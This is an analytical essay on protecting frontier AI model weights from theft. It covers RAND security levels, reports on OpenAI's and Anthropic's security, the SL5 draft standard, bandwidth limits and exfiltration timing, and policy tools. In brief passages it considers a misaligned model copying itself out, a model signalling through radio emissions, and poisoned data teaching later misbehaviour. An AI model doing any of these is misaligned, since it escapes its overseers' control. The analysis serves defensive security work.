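In 2024, RAND recommended eight urgent security measures that frontier companies had not yet fully put in place. It thought most of them were feasible within about a year. They included keeping fewer copies of the model weights, giving fewer people access to them, setting up insider-threat programmes, and hiring advanced outside teams to attack the defences.

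The Financial Times published its report on 4 December 2026. According to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately responded to its questions. The two people may have carried out the assessments, read them or only heard about them. The published accounts do not name the assessors or describe how much of the companies' systems they could inspect. On its own, the claim therefore deserves only moderate confidence.

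Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council, made a similar claim under her own name. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what is needed against China. Her statement is worth more than an anonymous one because she has studied the companies' security practices and has a reputation to lose if she is wrong. However, she may have relied on the same assessments as the two unnamed people, or be one of them, so the claim may not have three independent sources.

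Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the newspaper that the companies "could do a lot more". In the remarks Gupta quotes, she did not assign the companies a security level. She is one of the experts RAND thanked for contributing to its report, so her view is not entirely independent of the scale.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Gupta writes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic knows its own defences better than any outsider and has little reason to understate them. It added that it was investing in stronger safeguards, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. This last claim is weaker evidence,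 because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems and looks better if they are no further along.

When the Financial Times story appeared, Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. In the reply as Gupta reports it, Anthropic didn't dispute the assessment.

The premise is therefore well supported for Anthropic, which concedes it. For OpenAI, the specific evidence comes from Rosen, two unnamed people and a competitor's opinion. There is also a general reason to believe the premise for every frontier company, because according to RAND, some of the equipment needed to protect an internet-connected model from the strongest states did not yet exist in 2024. Designs for it have since appeared, such as RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, but the equipment must be built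 before it can protect a model.

Most coverage of the story was about China, but if Rosen is right that the companies are not fully at SL3, they may also be vulnerable to well-organised criminals or a single resentful employee. Gupta takes the reported level, "just below" SL3, to suggest that the companies can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers, but that would follow only if they had fully reached SL3. It is unclear from the published accounts whether "just below" means that some paperwork is missing or that a whole route to the weights is unguarded.

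Most of RAND's eight urgent measures correspond to items on the SL3 list. If Rosen is right that the companies still fall short of SL3, then after two and a half years they have not finished some of the work RAND thought possible in about a year. The companies may not have given it priority, or RAND may have been too optimistic about fast-growing firms that keep changing their systems. Either way, missing technology cannot explain the delay at SL3, though it can at SL5.

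Rosen said that reaching a higher security level would also mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, and that this could slow the development of new models. She thought the companies would need the government's help, including classified assessments of the threat.

### The companies' own standards and recent steps

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both are voluntary commitments to strengthen precautions, including security, as the company's models gain more dangerous capabilities.

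In 2024, RAND found that policies of this kind often named the attackers a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. If a company says only that its weights are safe from criminals, outsiders have no way to test the claim before a theft happens. RAND offered its lists of measures partly to fill this gap.

A list also has a weakness, because a company can concentrate on the items and neglect a danger peculiar to its own systems. Roughly for this reason, general security standards have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation set its own requirements. That is reasonable when the organisation alone bears the loss, but less so when the public would suffer too, since a company has no particular reason to weigh the public's loss as heavily as its own. The most useful commitment would name the attacker and the measures, and let an outsider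 test whether the measures work. In its August report, Anthropic did at least the first of these, naming the attackers its defences would not stop.

Both companies have also been recruiting people with intelligence experience. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from the American intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of another Financial Times report. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on the company's board. David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

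The companies are also changing their offices. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it separates its private meeting rooms from its public ones, with different rules for each. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper's account relies on a person familiar with each company's plans, but the appointments are public.

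The recruitment matches RAND's SL4 requirement for a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. SL4 requires this because states have methods that other attackers lack. The closed rooms and buildings probably do more to protect algorithmic insights than weights, since they limit who can overhear a conversation or read a whiteboard. None of these steps provides the isolated storage or special hardware that SL4 also requires.

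In a filing with the American stock market regulator before it went public, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had tried to get jobs at the company and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states or competitors might put pressure on employees after they are hired. Companies list almost every imaginable danger in such filings, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence. The statement about applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and a company can get into legal trouble for misinforming investors about facts.

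Applicants who use false names could be spies or ordinary frauds. If any of them work for a state, Anthropic already faces a method that RAND's experts thought only states could use. RAND's security levels include defences against this method mainly from SL4 upwards. According to the December reports, the company is at least one level below SL4.

Outsiders cannot see much of the information that would settle the question, including how many people at a company can reach the weights, how many copies exist, what the hired attackers broke into, and whether the company fixed what they found. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly publish everything, but argues that policymakers need to be able to discuss the defences with them in some detail.

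The companies may not fully know where they stand either. If state hackers typically stay hidden for years, a company can truthfully report no sign of theft while somebody is copying its files. A failed attack by its own testers is somewhat better evidence of security, but it shows only what those testers could do with their time and budget, and few testers have resources close to those of a class 5 attacker. On the day the Financial Times story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. In Reuters' account, he wanted them to assess the models' capabilities and safety measures and did not mention defences against theft.

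## What protection against the strongest states would require

RAND's 2024 report listed measures for SL5 but did not include a plan for building it. Two years later, engineers have begun to work out what facilities, chips and staff a company would need to protect its model weights from a state's top-priority operation. Their proposals differ in how much of a frontier company's work they try to protect, and those that protect less could be built sooner.

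### The draft standard

The most ambitious proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and about 100 engineers and security specialists take part in its technical work. The acknowledgements in the draft (version 0.1, March 2026) name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being mentioned does not imply agreement.

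The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a single requirement, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in. For example, one control covers vestibules with two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. The catalogue leaves their locations blank, and the SL5 draft fills in every entrance and exit of the secure area. Companies that already use the catalogue can therefore quickly see what SL5 would add.

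This version has 43 controls in ten families, ranging from access control to the supply chain. A company that met all 43 would still not reach SL5, because this version covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will add the rest, building on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. This version also has no measures specifically against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems, although Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as an insider threat and expect many of the defences against states to work against it too.

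The SL5 network design is intended for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more used internally than sold to customers. The network has no connection to the internet, so a company could train and use a model inside it, but would have to put a copy somewhere less secure to sell access online.

A researcher at such a company would leave her phone outside and work in a windowless room shielded against radio waves. Her computer would connect only to the company's isolated network, which may link several sites. The model weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single facility. She could try out code elsewhere on the network, where AI models would also run experiments in confined environments, but she could not open an interactive coding session inside an enclave. Her code would enter an enclave only after it had been tested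 and cryptographically signed, and the results would come back over a deliberately slow link.

The secure area includes the rooms where people use the network. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter it without an escort, and even they must be there in pairs. If companies apply this literally, they will have to put most of their researchers through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts.

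AI chips need protection from the servers that house them. A server's main processor normally has a lot of control over its AI chips, so an attacker who takes over the server may be able to read the model weights from the chips' memory. In the SL5 design, the AI chip controls what the server can see. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts it again before anything leaves. A nearby listener can also learn something from the radio emissions of ordinary equipment, and an advanced model might learn to send messages through them. Metal enclosures around the racks therefore weaken these emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

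### What has to start years ahead

The Task Force allows six months for switching on SL5. That is too short to build a site, design a chip or vet a workforce, so this work has to be done before the six months begin.

The draft bases its rules for buildings on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell, including where pipes and cables pass through, and the power supply must not reveal what the machines are doing. Builders can plan for this fairly easily in a new data centre, but in a finished one they would have to open up walls around equipment that the company wants to keep running. The rules are also unfinished, because the directive was not written for halls full of AI chips. Luis Cosio of the Task Force presented an adaptation called AI705 at a July 2026 workshop whose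 agenda NIST (2026) published.

Chips take longer because their makers have to include security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A customer who asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's processor for part of their protection, and the makers of such chips do not try to defend them against someone with physical access. A company could avoid part of the problem by running only programs that it has checked cannot leak the weights, alone or in combination. It would need less help from the chip maker, but its software would become more complicated.

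Preparing staff takes a long time because a company has to set up something like a private clearance system. Everybody fills in a form modelled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must announce their travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Some good researchers will presumably fail the vetting or refuse it, and a company that only discovers this during an emergency may be unable to replace them in time.

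Moving into a secure site would therefore take six months if the site already existed, with suitable chips installed and vetted staff ready to work there. A company has to pay for most of SL5 before deciding whether to use it. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### Running a finished model is easier

In August 2026 RAND published a design for secure inference data centres, which could be ready sooner. They would run trained models at SL5 to answer requests (inference), but would not train them. RAND says one could be built now with proven technologies.

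The design splits the data centre into partitions and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. A diode could have a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, so that no software fault could make the data flow backwards. A useful model has to receive questions and send answers, so it presumably needs at least one link each way. Engineers would also use formal methods, specifying exactly what a component may do and proving mathematically that its design complies. Such proofs are laborious, which is one reason to give each component as few features as possible. They also cover only what is specified, so a proof about the data a component passes on does not cover its radio emissions or the people guarding it.

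In March, Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, had described a similar approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, then cut every step and feature they could do without. This left a purpose-built data centre with fixed software, no network connection and hardly any staff on site. Its users have to accept delays and downtime.

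Few of these savings are possible in training. A finished model's weights no longer change, its software can stay the same for months, and the questions and answers going in and out are tiny compared with the weights. Training, however, takes in enormous amounts of outside data, any of which may carry an attack, and researchers keep changing the code. It also needs far more machines working together. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failure can stop a training run lasting several weeks. Someone then has to go in and repair the hardware. At a site that only runs finished models, staff can switch off a broken machine and leave it until the next scheduled visit, provided users can wait.

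This also explains why RAND says its design can be built "today" while the Task Force says 2028 or 2029. RAND's design leaves out most of what a frontier company does, and RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim that the design is ready to build comes from its own designers, who recommend detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

A secure inference site protects a model only after the model arrives. If a spy copied the weights from the training cluster the month before, the site's diodes make no difference. For the site to be worth its cost, the company must have trained the model somewhere reasonably secure and must delete or protect every other copy.

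Guo and Tomlinson's paper is a draft guideline, SP 800-239, which NIST wrote with the government's AI testing centre (then called CAISI) and opened for comment until 25 September 2026. It compares AI data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Unlike the SL5 draft, it deals with data centres that serve the public, and it discusses attacks such as flooding a model with requests that take a lot of computing. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. Buildings and staff are two of the slowest items in the SL5 draft, so a company that prepared only for SP 800-239 could fall years behind on both.

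RAND also has a standard for SL3, and NIST's agenda for the July workshop lists a talk on it by Jair Aguirre. A company that fully met the standard still could not count on stopping a state. But the standard may affect the companies sooner than the SL5 draft, because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have not quite reached SL3.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

One defence in the SL5 draft works even after an attacker has broken in. The link out of each weight enclave has a hardware limit, which software cannot raise, on how much data it can carry per second. The weights are so much larger than the model's answers that a slow link can carry the answers and still make copying the weights impractical. NIST's draft mentions the same idea for high-security data centres.

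A hypothetical model with 1.05 trillion parameters (weights), each stored in one byte, would fill a file of 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Sending that file would take about 2.3 hours over a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, and about 97 days at one megabit a second, a thousandth of that speed.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1.05 trillion parameters, one byte each | The same model, half a byte each | 10 billion parameters, one byte each |
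|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 4.9 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | 49 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 9 days |

A link of one megabit a second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second if each token takes up four bytes. That would serve some 600 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. A company could do much of its internal work within this bandwidth limit, but could not serve millions of customers. To stay within the limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results.

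The 97-day estimate assumes that the thief has the whole link to himself, can't shrink the file, and has only one way out. If he has to hide in a tenth of the traffic, he needs 2.7 years. If he stores each parameter in half a byte, which may make the model slightly worse, he needs only 49 days. If the company keeps the same weights in ten enclaves, each with its own link, a thief inside all of them can take a tenth from each and finish in under ten days. The defence hardly works for a small model, which the draft says needs other controls.

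State hackers often stay hidden for years, so they can wait even 97 days for a model to copy. A bandwidth limit helps if somebody notices the theft in time, or if the company sets the limit so low that the model is out of date before the copy is complete. At 100 kilobits a second, a full copy takes 2.7 years, but only about 60 AI agents can work at once.

A slow link does little to protect small files. At one megabit a second, fifty thousand lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, can be copied out in 16 seconds, so an algorithmic insight could be stolen before anybody looked at the traffic. Distillation also remains possible, because the link exists to carry the model's answers, and at that speed it can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day. By comparison, American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens over nearly two years.

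Encryption keys are even smaller, typically 256 bits. The draft requires companies to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. A spy who stole such a disk would then need only the key, which would cross the link in less than a thousandth of a second, so the draft also calls for keys to be kept in hardware that the server cannot read. The limit also applies only to outgoing data, so it cannot stop anyone from sabotaging the model with poisoned incoming data.

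### The cost in money and research speed

The Institute for Progress's figure of tens of billions of dollars, from Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is for government-owned sites that companies would help to run. It includes the chips, power and buildings that any large AI data centre needs, so the extra cost of security is smaller, perhaps much smaller. The defender would spend at least ten times what RAND's strongest attacker can spend on one operation, but that money would go towards defending against many operations and would also pay for a working data centre.

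Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Engineers could test the equipment there, and staff could learn to work under the rules. The sites could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered how dangerous it was only after training it.

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the loss of research speed, and the 10 per cent in Aschenbrenner's essay only illustrates a point about competition. The loss would be uneven, because people who work without the weights could keep testing code much as before. The longest delays would be in training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the study of a model's inner workings, which all need direct access to the weights.

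Suppose a researcher needs five ten-minute attempts to fix a fault in a training program. Normally she is done within an hour. If testing and signing take half a day for each attempt, she needs more than two and a half days. Automated tests could shorten the wait, and she would learn to check more before submitting. Safety researchers who study a model's inner workings would face the same wait.

### Would it work?

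A sceptic might object that no company can keep a model's weights from a determined state while hundreds of people and programs use them every day. Every user, repair and software update is a possible way in, and a patient attacker needs only one. The sceptic would conclude that the only sure protection is not to create the weights. Companies' current practices give this objection some support. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force's work on the standard, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back.

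The SL5 design is meant to let researchers send questions and code to a model without ever holding a copy of its weights. A state that blackmailed a researcher could therefore question the model through her and have her submit code, which others would test. To get the weights, it would also have to either corrupt the testing or recruit both one of the few custodians and a second person, and then move a terabyte of data past the link. Each step would take time and might expose the operation.

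This reply works well for a site that only runs a model. It is weaker for training, where more people and more outside data come near the weights. It also depends on the chips being sound. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other defence, and they claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. The design therefore offers no certainty, as the sceptic says, but a state that has to spend years and risk exposure to steal one model will steal fewer. How many fewer is a guess until somebody builds such a site and lets skilled people attack it.

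Another objection, which also applies to RAND's lists, is that a checklist measures compliance rather than security. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The control against copying data out calls for tests but lets the company decide how often to run them. Comer and Young also question the method itself, because they think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited gains and designers do better to remove whatever an attacker could use.

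A list is still useful because a company needs specifications to order a chip or a building from a supplier. It can't just ask for something that China can't break into. Testing whether the finished site keeps attackers out requires real attacks. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. These exercises would answer most of the objection, but the draft doesn't require them.

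### Questions the draft leaves open

Some open questions are about engineering details that greatly affect cost. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how slow the outgoing link should be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They do not know whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, or whether chips with the right features will be on sale in time. They are also unsure whether commercial encryption devices are strong enough. The NSA certifies stronger ones, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

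A private company may not be able to do the vetting required. An employer can use only the records it may legally see, and some American states, including California and Illinois, restrict how it may monitor its staff. Companies also employ many foreigners and have offices abroad, and the draft does not yet explain how to screen people there to the same standard. According to the draft, the government may have to help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

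Screening outside data depends on research that has not yet succeeded. A company has to keep all outside data in a separate area until it has checked the data for hidden attacks, such as text that would teach a model to misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, but they still require companies to use these checks and to spend money on better ones.

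The most consequential question for frontier companies may be how to train one model across several sites. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, because even several encryption devices in a row might not protect a long-distance link from a state. Anything too large for the slow link has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier who brings one 1.05-terabyte disk a day delivers as much data as a steady link of about 97 megabits a second. The delay is a bigger problem than the volume, because chips that train a model together normally exchange updates all the time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could train separately and combine their results once a day, but they call the idea speculative. If it doesn't work, a company that wants SL5 has to fit its largest training run into a single site.

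## Whether companies will protect themselves without being required to

The argument's fifth premise is that companies will not do enough about security on their own. Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, as saying that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more." OpenAI and Anthropic already put money and effort into security, so the dispute is about whether their own interests will lead them to do as much as the public needs.

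### The argument from incentives

In an invented example, a company can spend $2 billion on security to cut the chance that a state steals its best model from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion. Cutting the chance by 15 percentage points therefore saves the company an average of $0.75 billion and society an average of $7.5 billion. After subtracting the $2 billion cost, the company is $1.25 billion worse off and society is $5.5 billion better off, so a board that looks only at the company's accounts will refuse to spend the money.

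The company would have this reason to refuse even without competitors. Competition adds another, as Aschenbrenner argued, because a company that slows its research to improve security falls behind rivals that do not. Senator Adam Schiff made a similar argument in October 2026, saying that the industry had too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. An American law would solve this problem among American companies, but not between them and Chinese ones.

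Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggests that delay matters more to the company than money. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the $2 billion in the example would be about 1.5 per cent of that. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that its business will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that believes this will find it much harder to give up two months than $2 billion. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

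### Why companies might protect themselves anyway

The example depends heavily on the $5 billion. If a theft cost the company more than about $13.3 billion, cutting the chance of one by 15 percentage points would be worth more than $2 billion to it, and it would spend the money even if no law required it to. A loss of $13.3 billion is small relative to the value of a leading AI company. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so its shareholders would lose that much if news of a theft took just over 1 per cent off its value.

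However, investors can only react to a theft they hear about, and state hackers are good at staying hidden. If only one theft in four came to light, the share price would have to fall by about 4 per cent after each discovered theft to give the company the same incentive. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that a disappointing quarter would lower Anthropic's value by about that much, so a fall of this size is quite possible. But investors might also hardly care, because the company still has its model after a theft, and a foreign intelligence agency can't openly sell the stolen copy to American banks.

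Once a company goes public, a 2023 SEC rule also requires it to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A theft can endanger the public without being material, and a company can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed. Listing many risks in a filing may even weaken a company's incentive to protect itself, because shareholders who lose money after a theft will find it harder to argue that the company hid the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic warned investors about insiders and hackers working for states.

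Customers also push companies to improve security, but mostly to protect the customers' own data. A bank that sends confidential documents to a model wants strong logins, good access records and a quick response to intruders. These measures also make the model's weights harder to steal. But the bank has no particular reason to pay for a slow link out of the enclave that holds the weights, or for metal shielding around the racks, because it loses nothing if China gets a copy of the model.

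Companies also have an interest in each other's security. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could bring public anger and new regulation on the whole industry. More careful companies therefore have a reason to ask for common rules, but less careful ones have little reason to improve, since their rivals bear part of the damage.

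These incentives have led to real security work. By 2025 Anthropic had announced sweeps of its offices for hidden listening devices and had built an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. But the company admitted in August 2026 that its defences would not stop sophisticated state hackers. Self-interest has therefore brought Anthropic near SL3, but there is no sign that it will soon bring the company to SL5, which costs much more and slows research more.

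### Two voluntary commitments

A company can try to bind itself with a public promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. Under the 2025 version, if a model could help a state with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would add security protections before releasing it. The company also pledged in the policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

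Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic gave up the promise in the case where keeping it would put the company at the greatest disadvantage, as the argument from incentives would lead us to expect. The change can also be defended, because the public may gain nothing if a careful company pauses while a careless one a month behind it carries on.

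The new policy relies more on published risk reports, and Anthropic admitted its weaknesses in one of these in August. The company now promises less but tells the public more about its current situation. Even without the old pledge, it later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A written promise may therefore matter less than the judgement of the people running the company, which gives outsiders little assurance about how it will act in five years, when different people may be in charge.

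On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month.

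In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The force then gave frontier companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It will be easy to see whether the companies meet this deadline, but harder to tell whether the auditors examine defences against theft or whether the companies act on the findings.

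The companies also have reasons to cooperate that do not appear in the accord. In June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. An executive who remembers this will hesitate to ignore a White House request. However, the pressure depends on what one administration wants at the time, and a company can't plan around that when a data centre takes years to build.

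### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. A company that publishes a framework but doesn't follow it breaks the law and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

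SB 53 lets each company choose its own level of security. A company could publish a plan designed to stop criminals, follow it, and still comply with the law even if a nation-state copied its model weights. It can also lower its standard, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the law makes these promises enforceable but sets no minimum, lawyers might advise companies to promise less.

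Its definition of an incident is also narrow. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency copied a model and kept it for later, the theft would not meet this definition, though this is the kind of theft that people concerned about China fear.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it adds little pressure on companies to reach a particular security level.

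The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a result. Article 55 tells developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". Companies can show that they comply by signing the accompanying code of practice, which asks them to name the attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which corresponds roughly to SL3. Signatories must also consider any other attackers they expect, and a company that has publicly warned about state hackers would struggle to argue that it does not expect them.

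The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and issued requests for information that month. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was $35 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $1.05 billion. That is close to the $1.25 billion that the company in the invented example saves by neglecting security. But a fine deters a company only if it expects to be caught, and the Commission would have to show that the company's security was inadequate when there is no settled definition of "adequate".

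American regulators can also use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about recent security incidents. It can act against a company that deceives its customers about security. Even if a company is honest about its weak security, the commission can act if the weakness is likely to do consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. This second test is easier to apply to leaked customer data than to stolen model weights, because the people harmed by a stolen model may never have been the company's customers and may be hard to identify.

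### Mandates, liability and government help

A mandate makes the company in the example spend the $2 billion whether or not it is in the company's interest. It is the most direct tool and the easiest to get wrong, because a regulator does not know the real figures either. If the spending cut the chance of theft by only 3 percentage points, it would save society $1.5 billion, less than it cost. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap or well understood. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL3 requires, so a legislator could reasonably demand it now. Requiring SL5 now would be premature because it depends on equipment that nobody has finished building.

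A mandate also needs a penalty large enough to matter. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad House proposal, set penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, fines would take about three years and five months to reach $1.25 billion. Stopping a company from training or selling a model would hurt it much sooner.

Liability leaves the choice of measures to the company. If it had to pay the full $50 billion after a theft, spending $2 billion on security would save it $7.5 billion on average, so it would not need a regulator to require the spending. In practice, victims would have to show that the weights came from that company, that it had been careless, and that the stolen model caused their loss, and a thief working for a foreign state will not provide that evidence. Liability is better suited to cases where a model breaks into somebody's computers while its developer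 is running it, because the developer and the victim are then both known.

A subsidy of a little over $1.25 billion would also make the spending worthwhile for the company. But this seems an odd use of public money when Anthropic has $131.7 billion, and it would not recover the time lost to security work. The case is better for subsidising what every company needs but none wants to pay for alone, such as prototypes of secure data centres.

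The government could instead refuse to buy from companies with weak security. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 included a condition of this kind for frontier models, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that it relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Security evaluation is further along than other kinds, since RAND has lists of measures that a buyer could put in a contract. But the government may not be an important enough customer to make companies comply. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and nine months later the company went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

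Intelligence agencies can give companies knowledge they cannot buy. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, wants the government to provide companies with specialised expertise and classified threat assessments. In the example, if such help provided the same protection for $0.7 billion instead of $2 billion, the company would pay for it without being required to. A House bill reproduced on congress.wiki would have the government study which levels of security, if any, need its substantial involvement, including in vetting staff and catching spies. Such help does not reduce the cost of delay, and it gives the agencies more influence over the companies.

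These tools work best together. A mandate can bring every company up to SL3, since the measures for that level are known, while the government shares intelligence and pays for prototypes to make higher levels cheaper. Congress would also need to know how well the companies are protecting themselves. The draft Great American AI Act would have asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to audit the protection of model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

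### The bills in Congress

The idea of a federal security duty dates back to at least 2024, when a bill before the US Congress included a section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House committee approved eleven bills drawn from the Great American AI Act in July 2026, but none had reached a vote of the whole House by mid-September.

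By December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Companies follow their own risk frameworks, and licensed private organisations check them | No binding federal safety standards |
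| MONITOR Act | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model, and private organisations do the testing | No Republican co-sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards before internal or outside use | Most measures start only after 18 months |

The clearest security duty is in the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require each large developer to describe how it uses "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording is close to California's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. That official could require something like SL3, or little more than a document. The text also counts any unauthorised access to the weights as a critical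 incident, even if nobody is hurt. Another bill in the US House of Representatives (2026), drafted in June, also counts attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success.

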